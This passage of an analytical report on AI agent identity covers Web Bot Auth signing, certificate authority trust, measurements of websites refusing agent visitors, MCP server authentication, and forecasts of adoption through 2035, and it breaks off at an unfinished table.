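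*Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome's decision to distrust certain CA keys from March 2027 concerns P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Kade (2026) checked 64 large sites in *Chrome P-256 Certificate Warning* and found that eight, including Gmail, would trigger a warning. The joint statement doesn't indicate whether P-256 is what the AI models weakened, and it gives no more information about Ed25519, the elliptic-curve method that agents commonly use for signing.

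An operator issuing agent keys today should therefore plan for the possibility of having to replace its algorithm. Every Web Bot Auth operator publishes its public keys, so an attacker who could compute private keys from them would have a ready list of targets. The operator could replace its old key with one of a new type, but that works only if websites already have software for the new type. Intermediaries could install this software for their customers fairly quickly, while sites that do their own checking would take longer. The operator would also need to replace the directory's web certificate, because otherwise an attacker could forge that certificate and substitute a key.

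Breaking a signature algorithm would do more damage to records than to ordinary requests. A request signed last month has expired, so forging another with the same date gains an attacker nothing. But a signed mandate to spend money, or a log that an auditor may read in 2030, has to remain credible for years, and if the algorithm were broken, anyone could forge one with an old date. Operators can protect such records now by registering each one's creation time in an independent log, or by adding a quantum-resistant signature, whose 2,420 bytes hardly matter in a document that is signed once.

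The replacement, ML-DSA, is also open to doubt. It relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and in the same week Anthropic published separate research that weakens its mathematical basis. Anthropic said the method doesn't break ML-DSA in practice but made the company somewhat less confident in the algorithm's long-term security. SLH-DSA would avoid the problem because it uses only hash functions, but its signatures are more than three times as large. Agent frameworks written now should let operators change algorithms through a setting, because nobody can be sure which algorithm they will want in 2030.

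This may slow the deployment of agent identity somewhat. Google and Cloudflare, which employ the lead editors of Web Bot Auth, both now have urgent cryptographic work to do in 2027. But few agents have keys yet, so there is much less to replace than on the web.

### Who could distrust a bad issuer today

Browser makers can remove a failed CA because they control the lists in billions of browsers. No comparable list exists for agents.

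| Source of the agent's identity | Who can withdraw trust | How far that reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Key directory on the operator's domain | Each website or its intermediary | That site, or the intermediary's customers |
| The directory's web certificate | Browser makers and maintainers of other trust lists | Software that uses their lists |
| OAuth token for a tool | The tool's authorisation server | Tools that rely on that server |
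| Card network's agent programme | The card network | Shops taking part |
| Company's internal issuer | The company | Its own systems |

If an operator signed requests for scammers, Cloudflare could stop recognising its agents, but a shop behind another intermediary would keep accepting them. Nobody would have to publish the evidence, hear the operator's side or tell other intermediaries. The root programmes' decisions about Entrust and eMudhra, by contrast, followed public incident reports in which outsiders could ask questions.

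Existing root programmes are unlikely to take on this work. Hurst notes that in June 2026 Chrome stopped accepting new website certificates that also identify clients. Hurst agrees with separating the two uses, but notes that no public system has yet replaced these certificates for services at different organisations that need to recognise each other. Companies mostly use API keys and lists of permitted network addresses instead. There is no public system for recognising agents from unfamiliar operators either.

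Cloudflare helped write Web Bot Auth, filters traffic for websites, and may also become a CA. It announced that it was applying in *Building a certificate authority for the whole Internet* (2026), and Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that it has applied to four root programmes. If Cloudflare mishandled web certificates, browser makers could remove it as they removed Symantec. If it wrongly vouched for an agent operator, a shop could only override Cloudflare's judgment or stop using its service.

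### Do incidents slow adoption?

Certificate authority (CA) failures don't seem to have slowed HTTPS, which kept spreading quickly while Google was removing one of the largest CAs. The failures led to reform, but slowly. Chrome didn't fully enforce Certificate Transparency until almost seven years after the DigiNotar break-in, and the reform needed a company that could make every CA comply.

Outages such as Slack's, by contrast, gave other companies a reason to avoid DNSSEC. A website whose CA fails can get a free certificate from another CA within minutes, and it would lose visitors if it went back to unencrypted pages. Customers would notice little difference if a domain owner stopped using DNSSEC.

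Few agents currently sign, so, as with DNSSEC, a shop would lose very little by switching off signature checks after a scandal. A popular framework that creates keys for its users could cause such a scandal by repeating eMudhra's mistake. Debian, a version of Linux, had a similar problem between 2006 and 2008, when a faulty change left its users with keys drawn from only about 32,000 possibilities for each type and size. If that happened to agents in 2027, many shops would probably stop checking signatures. Once most of a shop's automated orders arrive signed, it would have more reason to demand repairs, but it would still need someone with the authority to order them.

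## How far agent identity had spread by late 2026

By December 2026, several of the largest agent operators had begun to sign their requests, and the big intermediaries could check the signatures. But some of these operators signed only part of their traffic, and many could also prove who they were by an older method that websites already accepted.

### Who signs

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Seven agents had a stable name and a published list of network addresses that websites could check requests against. Six used a name like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made their requests look like a person's.

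The Index may miss some signing because it relies on public documents and correspondence with developers and didn't test the agents' traffic. It also leaves out tools that only programmers would use. By August 2025, Cloudflare was recognising signatures from Goose, an open-source agent made by Block, and from Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent out remote browsers.

Bigger companies have followed since.

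| Operator | What signs | Since | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, and now ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | July 2025 | Outgoing requests |
| Amazon | AgentCore Browser, a remote browser for customers' agents | October 2025 | Browsers for which the customer turns signing on |
| Google | Google-Agent | Documented in May 2026 | A subset of requests |
| Meta | Muse, a personal assistant, and a search crawler | About 12 October 2026 | A small number of requests |

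DataDome, which sells bot detection, dates OpenAI's first signatures to 25 July 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer, came across one soon afterwards and published the headers. The agent called itself Chrome but carried a signature from chatgpt.com. OpenAI had signed the method and path as well as the site's name, which limits replay, but the signature stayed valid for an hour. Cloudflare recommends about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated requests, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

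OpenAI's newer Cloud browser can't yet sign in to websites or complete payments, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The browser's signatures therefore mostly help websites recognise an agent that reads pages, although a shop has more to lose from an agent that places orders.

Amazon offers its customers signing so that their agents meet fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop bots (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025)). Each customer chooses whether to turn it on, through a setting described in AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported at the launch that all customers shared one signing key and that Amazon planned to give them separate ones later. With the shared key, a shop can't use the signature to block one customer's misbehaving agent without also blocking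 other customers' agents.

Google is the most cautious of the four. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells websites to keep checking network addresses, which it calls "the de facto standard", because Google doesn't sign every request. Meta hasn't announced its signatures. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome spotted them in traffic. Muse, which shops for people from cloud servers, had not previously identified itself to websites. Segura didn't say what percentage of Meta's requests were signed, but noted that DataDome still needed other methods to recognise most of them.

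### Who checks

OpenAI lists four companies that check its signatures automatically: Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN and Vercel. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers. Fingerprint, which helps websites detect fraud, offers not to flag agents as malicious if their operators register them (Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth Implementation*).

Verifying an agent's signature doesn't automatically let the agent in. Site owners on Vercel don't have to do anything to admit OpenAI's Cloud browser. On Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN, OpenAI tells site owners to set a rule that allows it, which some will never do. *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* (Chokshi, 2025) explains that Akamai's system verifies the signature, and then the customer chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

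*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) reports that Cloudflare and Akamai, which can both check signatures, together stand in front of 49% of the roughly 4,700 popular sites in its sample. The share of popular sites where signatures are checked could be higher, because other intermediaries also check them, or lower, because some customers may not use the bot controls.

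Some sites check agents' signatures themselves. SeatGeek, which sells event tickets, added a check for ChatGPT's signatures to its own gateway software. Its engineers warn that small errors can make valid signatures fail, such as including the search terms at the end of a web address in the signed path, or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. They found mismatches by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's open-source code and comparing the results. A company with a software team can do this, but few small shops would try.

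### Nobody seems to publish the signing share

No operator or intermediary appears to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature. Cloudflare could probably calculate it for its own network. Its public statistics site, Cloudflare Radar, charts the traffic of individual agents and links to their keys, as in *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*. The site's *AI Insights* tracks how many of the top 200,000 domains have adopted various standards for agents, but not how many requests are signed.

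Verified traffic from AI assistants may be concentrated, judging by one site's logs. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied four weeks of requests to their company's collection of YouTube summaries in October and November. They counted only Cloudflare-verified page fetches that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity made for users. Almost all came from ChatGPT. Claude accounted for under 0.2%, and Cloudflare verified none of the requests that named Perplexity.

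Cloudflare's verification accepts proof other than signatures, so these figures don't show how many of the fetches OpenAI signed. But if other sites have a similar mix, OpenAI alone could raise the signed share from near zero to a large majority by signing its fetches. The logs leave out agents that don't name themselves, and other sites may attract different agents.

### How much traffic comes from bots

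Without a figure for how much traffic is signed, people often quote the share of web traffic that comes from bots, a much broader category than agents. Published figures for bot traffic vary widely because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bots among all web requests, Cloudflare | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Bots among requests for web pages, Cloudflare | June 2026 | 57.4% |
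| Bots among all requests, Fastly | January 2026 | 49% |
| AI bots among requests for web pages, Cloudflare | 2025 average | 4.2% |
| AI bots among bot requests, Akamai | November 2025 | Nearly 1% |

The first figure comes from TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The second comes from Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as reported by PPC Land, and excludes traffic such as video, games and mobile apps (VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*). A person's browser requests each page and then its pictures and scripts, while many bots request only the page. Bots therefore make up a larger share of page requests than of all requests.

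Bots' share of all requests rose only about five percentage points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared Prince's announcement, which used a different measure, with a figure of 30% from nine months earlier that matches the earlier share of all requests. It also raised the possibility that bots would reach 90% in another year.

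AI bots account for a small part of this traffic, and many of them are crawlers that collect pages for search engines or for training models. DataDome counted 17.7 billion "AI agent requests" on its network in the second quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the first, but that count includes Meta's crawlers. Intermediaries would need to agree on a narrower definition of an agent request before they could usefully measure what share of them are signed.

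Fastly, another content delivery network, classed 99% of its bot traffic in January as unwanted or unverifiable, so at most 1% was both wanted and able to prove its origin by any method. Fastly sells protection against bots, and "unwanted" is partly a matter of opinion, but the figure suggests that little automated traffic can prove its origin.

### Websites refuse names that agents can't prove

Chen and colleagues tested how websites treat a visitor that calls itself an AI agent. Their system, PARALLAX, requests the same page many times within a minute or two. Some requests identify the visitor as Chrome, and others use one of several other names, such as ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page for someone. The requests are otherwise practically identical. PARALLAX counts a refusal only if three Chrome requests for the page succeed during the same period, so a site that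 is down or blocks the researchers' network doesn't count.

The researchers started with the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026 and ended up with 4,705 usable sites. These results are from their university's network.

| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
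| GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% |

An unknown but honest-looking bot got into far more sites than one that falsely called itself ChatGPT-User. Most sites want Google's crawler to visit, but about a fifth refused the fake one (the Googlebot row), probably because it came from an address that Google doesn't use. Many sites seem to treat the fake ChatGPT-User as an impostor too.

The intermediaries set many of these rules. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User and 0.9% refused the unknown bot. Akamai's customers refused both more often, with 45% refusing ChatGPT-User and 32% the unknown bot. Site owners rarely announced the rules in robots.txt, the file that tells bots where they may go. In 88% of cases where a site refused an agent fetching a page for a user, the file didn't forbid the visit.

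The 21% figure applies only to popular sites accessed from this network. In smaller samples, 16% of sites refused ChatGPT-User from a home connection and 12% from an Australian data centre. Among less popular sites, 8% to 11% refused the agents that fetch pages for users.

Chen and colleagues couldn't send requests from OpenAI's or Anthropic's own servers, but they could ask Anthropic's Claude to fetch a page. They gave it 180 pages that had refused their imitation of Claude-User. The real Claude-User fetched 77% of them and declined to fetch another 14% because of the sites' stated wishes. Sites blocked it on only 2%. It also fetched 95% of 60 pages that had admitted the imitation.

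Both visitors used the same name, but the real one came from a network address on Anthropic's published list. The real one also ran on different software, which may explain some of the difference. The test covered only one company's fetcher, so the 77% might not hold for ChatGPT.

### Why large operators can put off signing

These results give operators a reason either to prove their agents' names or to hide them. When Chen and colleagues' simplest client identified itself as Chrome instead of as an AI agent, 61% of the refusals disappeared. An operator that can't prove its agent's name therefore gets more pages if the agent poses as a person's browser, as six agents in the Index did.

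An operator that can prove its name does better, but Anthropic proved its name with an IP address rather than a signature. Cloudflare likewise accepts any of three kinds of proof for its Verified status: a signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable name, or a reverse DNS lookup. A large company that runs its agents on its own servers can easily publish such a list and doesn't have to manage signing keys.

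The test suggests that signing would add little for such a company. Sites blocked Anthropic's fetcher on about four of the 180 pages. Signatures might have recovered those four, and perhaps a few that ended in errors, but not the pages that the fetcher declined to fetch. In the threshold model, an operator with a published address list would get little immediate benefit from signing, even though proving its identity is valuable.

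Chen and colleagues recommend signatures mainly for everyone else, including developers who use open-source frameworks and don't have their own address range. Signing is probably the easiest way for an agent on a rented cloud server to prove its identity.

But a new agent doesn't have to call itself ChatGPT-User. If it used its own unfamiliar name, websites might refuse it at a rate closer to the unknown bot's 5.7%, or 0.9% on Cloudflare's sites. It would need proof of identity more urgently once it became popular enough for intermediaries to write rules about it, but by then its operator might be able to afford its own addresses. The pressure to sign is therefore strongest on operators whose agents websites recognise but whose traffic comes from shared servers or customers' computers. Remote-browser companies fit this description, and they were among the first to sign.

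Cloudflare has given operators more reason to provide some proof of their bots' identity. Its *BotBase for Operators* explains that Verified status increasingly determines whether sites on its network can easily allow a bot. Operators can now update their entries when they switch from address lists to signatures. They submit about seven times as many new bots for review each year as they did in 2023, according to PPC Land.

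Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on newly added domains, while still allowing search crawlers. This rule depends on the visitor's purpose, so proving who runs an agent may not get it in. It also gives operators a new reason to hide their agents, since they might lose access by making them easier to classify.

### What MCP servers ask for

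A site on the open web can show its pages to visitors it doesn't recognise, but a server that gives agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may hold private data or control somebody's account, so it has more reason to ask for credentials. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that many servers didn't ask for them.

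| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, in which a user logs in and grants access | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, which catalogue devices and services connected to the internet, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied properly. In a random check of 100, only one was not an MCP server.

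The sample leaves out servers on users' own computers, servers inside company networks, and any that the two catalogues missed. It also counts each combination of address and port separately, so one company can appear several times. An abandoned demonstration server carries as much weight as a server with a million users. The 40.55% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents connect without credentials.

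Most of the open servers the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect could read more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Zhou and colleagues then tested servers that used OAuth, and found at least one security flaw in every one of the 119 they could test, 325 flaws in all. Those 119 are less than 5% of the OAuth servers in the sample. The researchers kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised the now-deprecated automatic registration of clients. From these they removed:

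- 387 duplicates
- 32 that turned out to need no authentication
- 573 that they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls
- 7 that skipped the user's approval

The researchers selected servers that allow automatic registration, which made flaws in that feature more likely to turn up and meant leaving out some of the best-guarded servers. Their result still shows that OAuth often fails to protect a server in practice, but not that all OAuth servers on MCP have flaws.

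API keys and OAuth with automatic registration do not reliably show who runs an agent. At most, the 59% of servers that ask for credentials could identify an agent's operator, and the real share is probably much lower.

### Inside companies

It is hard to establish how many companies have given their own agents separate identities. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They caution that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and "experimenting" can mean a single trial. The survey doesn't measure how many companies have agent identities, though it gives a rough idea of how many might need them.

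In the MCP study, the 316 servers with strict company access controls refused the researchers access, so at least those companies were checking who connected. They may not have given their agents separate identities, though, since an employee's agent could be using the employee's own login.

The products that companies buy differ in how much they record. Thirteen of the 30 agents in the Index are platforms for automating business tasks. For many of these, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Without records of individual runs, a company that finds a wrongly changed invoice might know which platform changed it but not which run, or whose instructions it followed. The platforms also generally leave it to the customer to tell outsiders they are dealing with an AI system. A supplier that gets an email from such an agent may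 therefore have no sign that a person didn't write it, even if the company's own systems identify the agent correctly.

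## A forecast for agent identity

A forecast can start from how long earlier systems took to spread, then adjust for how agents differ. Nobody publishes the share of agent traffic that is signed, so there is no published trend to extend.

### How long earlier systems took

The table measures time from when people could realistically deploy a system, which isn't always when its standard came out. For example, DNSSEC is measured from 2005 because the 1997 version was unworkable. The table also includes IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system. IPv6's first complete specification came out in December 1998, according to APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024). "At most" means that a system had already passed that level by the date of the earliest useful figure.

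| System and measure | Deployable from | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS: page loads | Mid-1990s | At most 20 | About 22 | About 25, in Chrome |
| HTTPS: sites that default to it | Mid-1990s | About 21 | 22–31 | At most 31 |
| IPv6: users | 1998 | 13–19 | 27, by Google's count | Not reached |
| DNSSEC: signed domains | 2005 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
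| DNSSEC: users whose resolvers check | 2005 | At most 19 | Not reached | Not reached |
| RPKI: routes with a valid statement | 2012 | At most 7 | 12 | Not reached |
| Certificate Transparency: web certificates | 2013 | At most 8 | At most 8 | At most 8 |
| DMARC: large email domains with a record | 2015 | At most 8 | Not reached by 2025 | Not reached |
| Chip cards: US shops | 2015, when liability shifted | At most 1 | 1–3 | Not reached by 2018 |
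| Call signing: calls that arrive signed | 2018 | At most 7 | 8 | Not reached |
| Quantum-resistant encryption: human traffic to Cloudflare | 2024 | At most 1 | About 1 | Not reached |

Two of the 10% entries are inferred from other figures. Snyk (2016) found that the share of the top 500,000 sites redirecting visitors to HTTPS rose from 5.5% to 12.4% in the year to mid-2016, so it passed 10% during that year. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) found that RPKI coverage had grown 2.5 to 3 times since 2019, to about half, so it must have passed 10% before 2019.

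Counting each of the nine systems once, the median time to reach 50% was 11 or 12 years. OpenAI began signing requests with Web Bot Auth in July 2025, so the same pace would bring agent identity to 50% in 2036 or 2037. The range around that date is very wide, though. In the three fastest cases (quantum-resistant encryption, chip cards and Certificate Transparency), a few companies could make the change for everyone or penalize latecomers. DNSSEC needed millions of separate decisions and still hasn't reached 10% of domains.

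### Reference-class forecasting and its traps

Reference-class forecasting starts with how long similar past cases took, and only then considers what is special about the new one. This is a useful check on insiders, who tend to be optimistic. For example, Huston (2025), in *What's going on with IPv6?*, recalls that in the early 1990s nobody could conceive of the move to IPv6 taking more than five years.

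The method works badly if the list leaves out failures, which people tend to forget. In the 1980s, the European Community, national phone administrations and companies including IBM backed OSI, a rival to the internet's basic protocols. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email that ran on the protocols they hoped to replace. Official mandates for OSI then faded, and it went out of use as a set of protocols. OSI would get "not reached" in every column. Other failed systems probably left no statistics, so 11 or 12 years is likely too optimistic as a typical figure.

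Adoption figures also depend heavily on the denominator. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that 50.1% of Google's users connected over IPv6 on 28 March 2026. APNIC's worldwide figure at about the same time was 43% (Tom's Hardware, 2026). NANOG (2025), a network operators' mailing list, put RPKI coverage at the end of 2024 at about 54% of routes but 74% of traffic. When Thompson and colleagues excluded private addresses such as home routers, the HTTPS share for Chrome on Linux rose from 84% to nearly 97%.

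Adoption of many systems also levels off well below 100%. IPv6 adoption in the United States reached about 50% in 2017 and then flattened, according to APNIC's *[Podcast] The IPv6 transition* (2024). Call signing between the largest US phone carriers has stayed at 85%, according to TNS (2026).

### The logistic curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant are left. The logistic curve has this shape:

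p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here *p* is the share of adopters at time *t*, *t0* is the moment when the share reaches 50%, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging it gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t0)

The left side, called the log-odds, rises in a straight line. Two measurements are therefore enough to find the slope:

k = [ln(p2 / (1 − p2)) − ln(p1 / (1 − p1))] / (t2 − t1)

Suppose a share rises from 40% to 80% in four years. The log-odds rise from −0.41 to 1.39, so the slope *k* is 1.79 / 4, or about 0.45 per year. Going from 10% to 90% raises the log-odds by 4.39, from −2.20 to 2.20, which takes 9.8 years at that slope.

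The share of Firefox page loads that used HTTPS is a good real-world test of this. Willison (2025) quotes 39% for the start of 2016, and *Let's Encrypt Has Issued a Billion Certificates* (Aas and Gran, 2020) gives 58% for June 2017. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a *k* of 0.53 and puts the share at 50% in November 2016. Threatpost reported that a two-week average first passed 50% early in 2017, so the fitted date was only slightly early.

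A forecaster who drew this curve in mid-2017 would have predicted 85% for February 2020, reasonably close to the actual 81%. But the same curve gives 99% for late 2025, when the actual figure was still about 80%.

The forecaster could have allowed for a plateau by multiplying the curve by a ceiling, say 85%. Fitted to the same two points, the new curve predicts 78% for February 2020 and 85% for late 2025. The two curves looked about equally accurate in 2020, and only later data showed that one was badly wrong. Early figures for agents won't be enough to estimate the ceiling either.

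Short forecasts are safer than long ones. In *Exploring the Latest RPKI ROV Adoption Numbers* (May 2023), Madory and Snijders noted that valid RPKI coverage had risen from 35% to 43% of routes in a year, and predicted that it would pass 50% in about May 2024. It did so on 1 May 2024 (Madory, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). Extending their trend to February 2026 would have given 66%, but APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the actual figure at 60%.

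The next table applies the formula to six series. The IPv6 series starts at 40% of Google's users, the share that *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone* (Ford, 2022) reported for April 2022. The last column shows what a 25% share would become after four years at each pace.

| Series | Measurements | *k* | Years from 10% to 90% | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS on US federal sites, under an order | 31% to nearly 75%, 2015–2016 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 98% |
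| Quantum-resistant encryption at Cloudflare | Just over 50% to 73%, 2025–2026 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 92% |
| HTTPS in Firefox | 39% to 58%, 2016–2017 | 0.53 | 8.3 | 74% |
| DMARC records, under Gmail's and Yahoo's rules | 27% to 48%, 2023–2025 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 67% |
| RPKI routes | 43% to 60%, 2023–2026 | 0.25 | 18 | 48% |
| IPv6 at Google | 40% to 50%, 2022–2026 | 0.105 | 42 | 34% |

Call signing doesn't fit any such curve. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026), the share of calls arriving signed was still falling that month. It then jumped within months. A logistic curve assumes that many parties decide largely independently. When a few large ones matter most, adoption can stay flat for years and then jump. For example, Gouda and colleagues calculated that ten organisations could raise RPKI coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6.

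### Reasons to expect faster adoption

Agent identity depends on a few big parties too. A handful of companies run the most popular agents, and Cloudflare and Akamai alone handle traffic for about half of popular websites. The quantum-resistant encryption series is the best guide to how quickly signing and checking could spread, because it shows how much browser makers and an intermediary can change in a year or two when they agree on a default. It offers little evidence about when sites might refuse unsigned agents, since Cloudflare still accepts visitors who use the older encryption.

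AI-written code should make signing easier for everyone else. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The share of new servers with traces of coding agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A developer who has never read the signing standard can now have a coding agent implement and test it. This mostly helps people who already want to sign, though. Gouda and colleagues found that 47% of the older-type address blocks outside RPKI could be added with minimal technical effort, but their holders still hadn't added them.

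MCP's growth is another reason for optimism, but the popular figure of 70,000 servers in 15 months should be treated with caution. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers on public code sites and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, entries that nobody had bookmarked, and entries that weren't MCP servers or didn't clearly describe their tools. Even so, the number of public tools grew 36-fold in about a year, from 4,888 to 177,000, and monthly downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million. Downloads count installations, not use, and probably reflect developers experimenting.

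Fast growth makes old systems matter less. Suppose none of today's servers ever checks who runs an agent, but the number of servers triples and 60% of the new ones do. Then 40% of all servers would check. The total could rise quickly if the official MCP software made checking the default, but without that default, growth will add unprotected servers just as fast.

Stein also found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. If agents increasingly work through a browser, more of their activity will happen on the open web, where services have the least information about who is visiting.

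### Reasons to expect slower adoption

People still don't agree on what an agent's identity should identify. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, complains that a Web Bot Auth key identifies "the vendor, not the owner". A shop that mainly wants to know whether the customer approved an order may reasonably wait for a system that can show this.

Large operators also have an easy substitute for signatures, which is to publish a list of their network addresses. A similar workaround kept a shortage of internet addresses from forcing everyone to switch to IPv6, which was meant to replace the old addresses before they ran out. They ran out more than a decade ago, but networks had found a way to put many devices behind one shared address. Any network could do this alone, while IPv6 was useful only if others adopted it too. APNIC estimates that each old address now serves seven devices on average, and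 that prices of $30 to $40 per address no longer reflect any scarcity. Operators can also publish address lists without waiting for anyone else, so signatures may stay optional for as long as websites accept those lists.

Unreliable early tools also hurt IPv6, because people blamed the protocol when the tools failed. One automatic method for reaching IPv6 sites over old networks failed on 20–30% of connections, and another failed on about 40%. If websites wrongly reject valid signatures from agents, signing could get a similar reputation for being unreliable.

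Open-weight models, which anyone can download, probably reduce the share of agents that will eventually use cryptographic identity more than they slow its spread. Someone who runs such a model on a laptop has no large company to turn signing on for them, and a scammer has a strong incentive to keep it off.

Finally, Google and Cloudflare are also replacing their cryptographic algorithms. If that work takes engineers away from agents, it might cost a year.

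### Estimates for each setting

The ranges and probabilities below are the author's estimates. Each range has an 80% chance of containing the true share at the end of 2030, with a 10% chance that the share is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher.

"Signing" counts agent activity that carries proof of a key belonging to the agent or its operator. API keys, ordinary bearer tokens and address lists don't count. On the open web, signing covers only requests that intermediaries can recognise as coming from agents. "Verifying" and "enforcing" refer to the 10,000 most popular sites on the open web, publicly reachable MCP servers for tools, and the systems that agents use inside companies. "With a mandate" assumes that a law, a dominant company or a contract that shifts liability has imposed a requirement on much of the setting being forecast by the end of 2028.

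| Setting and measure | End of 2030, no mandate | End of 2030, with a mandate | Chance of 50% by end of 2035, no mandate | Chance of 50% by end of 2035, with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one company: signing | 30–75% | 50–90% | 80% | 90% |
| Inside one company: verifying | 25–70% | 45–85% | 75% | 90% |
| Inside one company: enforcing | 10–50% | 30–75% | 50% | 75% |
| Other organisations' tools: signing | 15–60% | 35–80% | 60% | 80% |
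| Other organisations' tools: verifying | 5–40% | 20–65% | 45% | 70% |
| Other organisations' tools: enforcing | 3–30% | 10–55% | 35% | 60% |
| Open web: signing | 30–85% | 50–95% | 75% | 90% |
| Open web: verifying | 40–85% | 50–90% | 85% | 90% |
| Open web: enforcing | 3–30% | 10–60% | 25% | 50% |

The range for signing on the open web comes almost directly from the logistic table. If about 25% of recognisable agent requests are signed today, which is a guess, four years of growth at the pace of the four series without a mandate would bring the share to between 34% and 92%. The forecast lowers the upper end to 85% because some operators won't want to sign, and the lower end to 30% because the starting share may be below 25%.

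The low end of the forecast is higher for verifying signatures because two intermediaries already serve about half of popular sites and can check signatures for their customers. The share would be lower across all websites, including abandoned ones.

Enforcement trails far behind because earlier systems mostly blocked noncompliance very late, as Chrome did with unencrypted pages, or not at all, as with unsigned phone calls. The main exceptions are Gmail's rules for bulk senders and Chrome's rule on certificate logging, where a single company could cut off anyone who didn't comply. Even if a tenth of popular sites penalise unsigned agents by the end of 2030, that share would have to grow at a *k* of 0.44, close to the pace of HTTPS in its best years, to reach half by the end of 2035.

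Estimates for signing are lower for tools from other organisations than for the open web, because so many different programs connect to those tools. But enforcing should follow verifying more closely there. A server with private data that requests proof of identity will usually reject an agent without it, whereas a shop may still serve that agent to make the sale.

Companies could deploy cryptographic identity for agents fastest because they control both the agents and the systems the agents log in to. But many will let agents keep using employees' logins for years, since this works and nobody outside the company can see it.

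A mandate helps less than its supporters might hope, judging by DMARC, which spread more slowly under Gmail's and Yahoo's rules than quantum-resistant encryption did without any. The chance of a mandate by the end of 2028 is about 40% inside companies, mainly through government contracts and large customers, and about 30% in each of the other settings. For enforcing on the open web, that gives an overall chance of

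0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 25% = 32.5%

of reaching half of popular sites by the end of 2035.

### Other published forecasts

Dated forecasts of how many agents will sign are hard to find. Companies that sell related products have published looser expectations.

Transmit Security, which sells identity products, expects agents to become the most active users of some business applications and marketplaces between 2027 and 2029. They would then account for most task-oriented activity in areas such as travel and shopping between 2029 and 2032, and for most activity across web applications by the early to mid-2030s. The company calls these dates estimates and says the last one depends on identity and payment systems maturing too. It benefits if customers believe that agents are coming and that identity is holding them back.

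That forecast is about how much people will use agents, so it doesn't contradict the table above. Together, the forecast and the table suggest that agents could do most of the shopping on the web before most shops penalise unsigned agents. People may not wait for cryptographic identity to mature before shopping through agents, since agents already buy things without it.

Akamai says that adoption of Web Bot Auth and two payment-related schemes "will take time" and require investment from all parties. Its caution deserves some weight because it sells products that check these signatures and so has little reason to predict slow adoption. CHEQ says that adoption "is moving fast" but gives no figures.

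Prosopo (2026), another bot-detection company, expects most sites to adopt the approach it sells, judging signed agents by identity and everything else by behaviour. This fits the low estimates for enforcing, because a site that can score unsigned visitors by behaviour doesn't need to penalise them for having no signature.

### Events that would change the estimates

| Event | Estimate affected | Now | Afterwards |
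|---|---|---|---|
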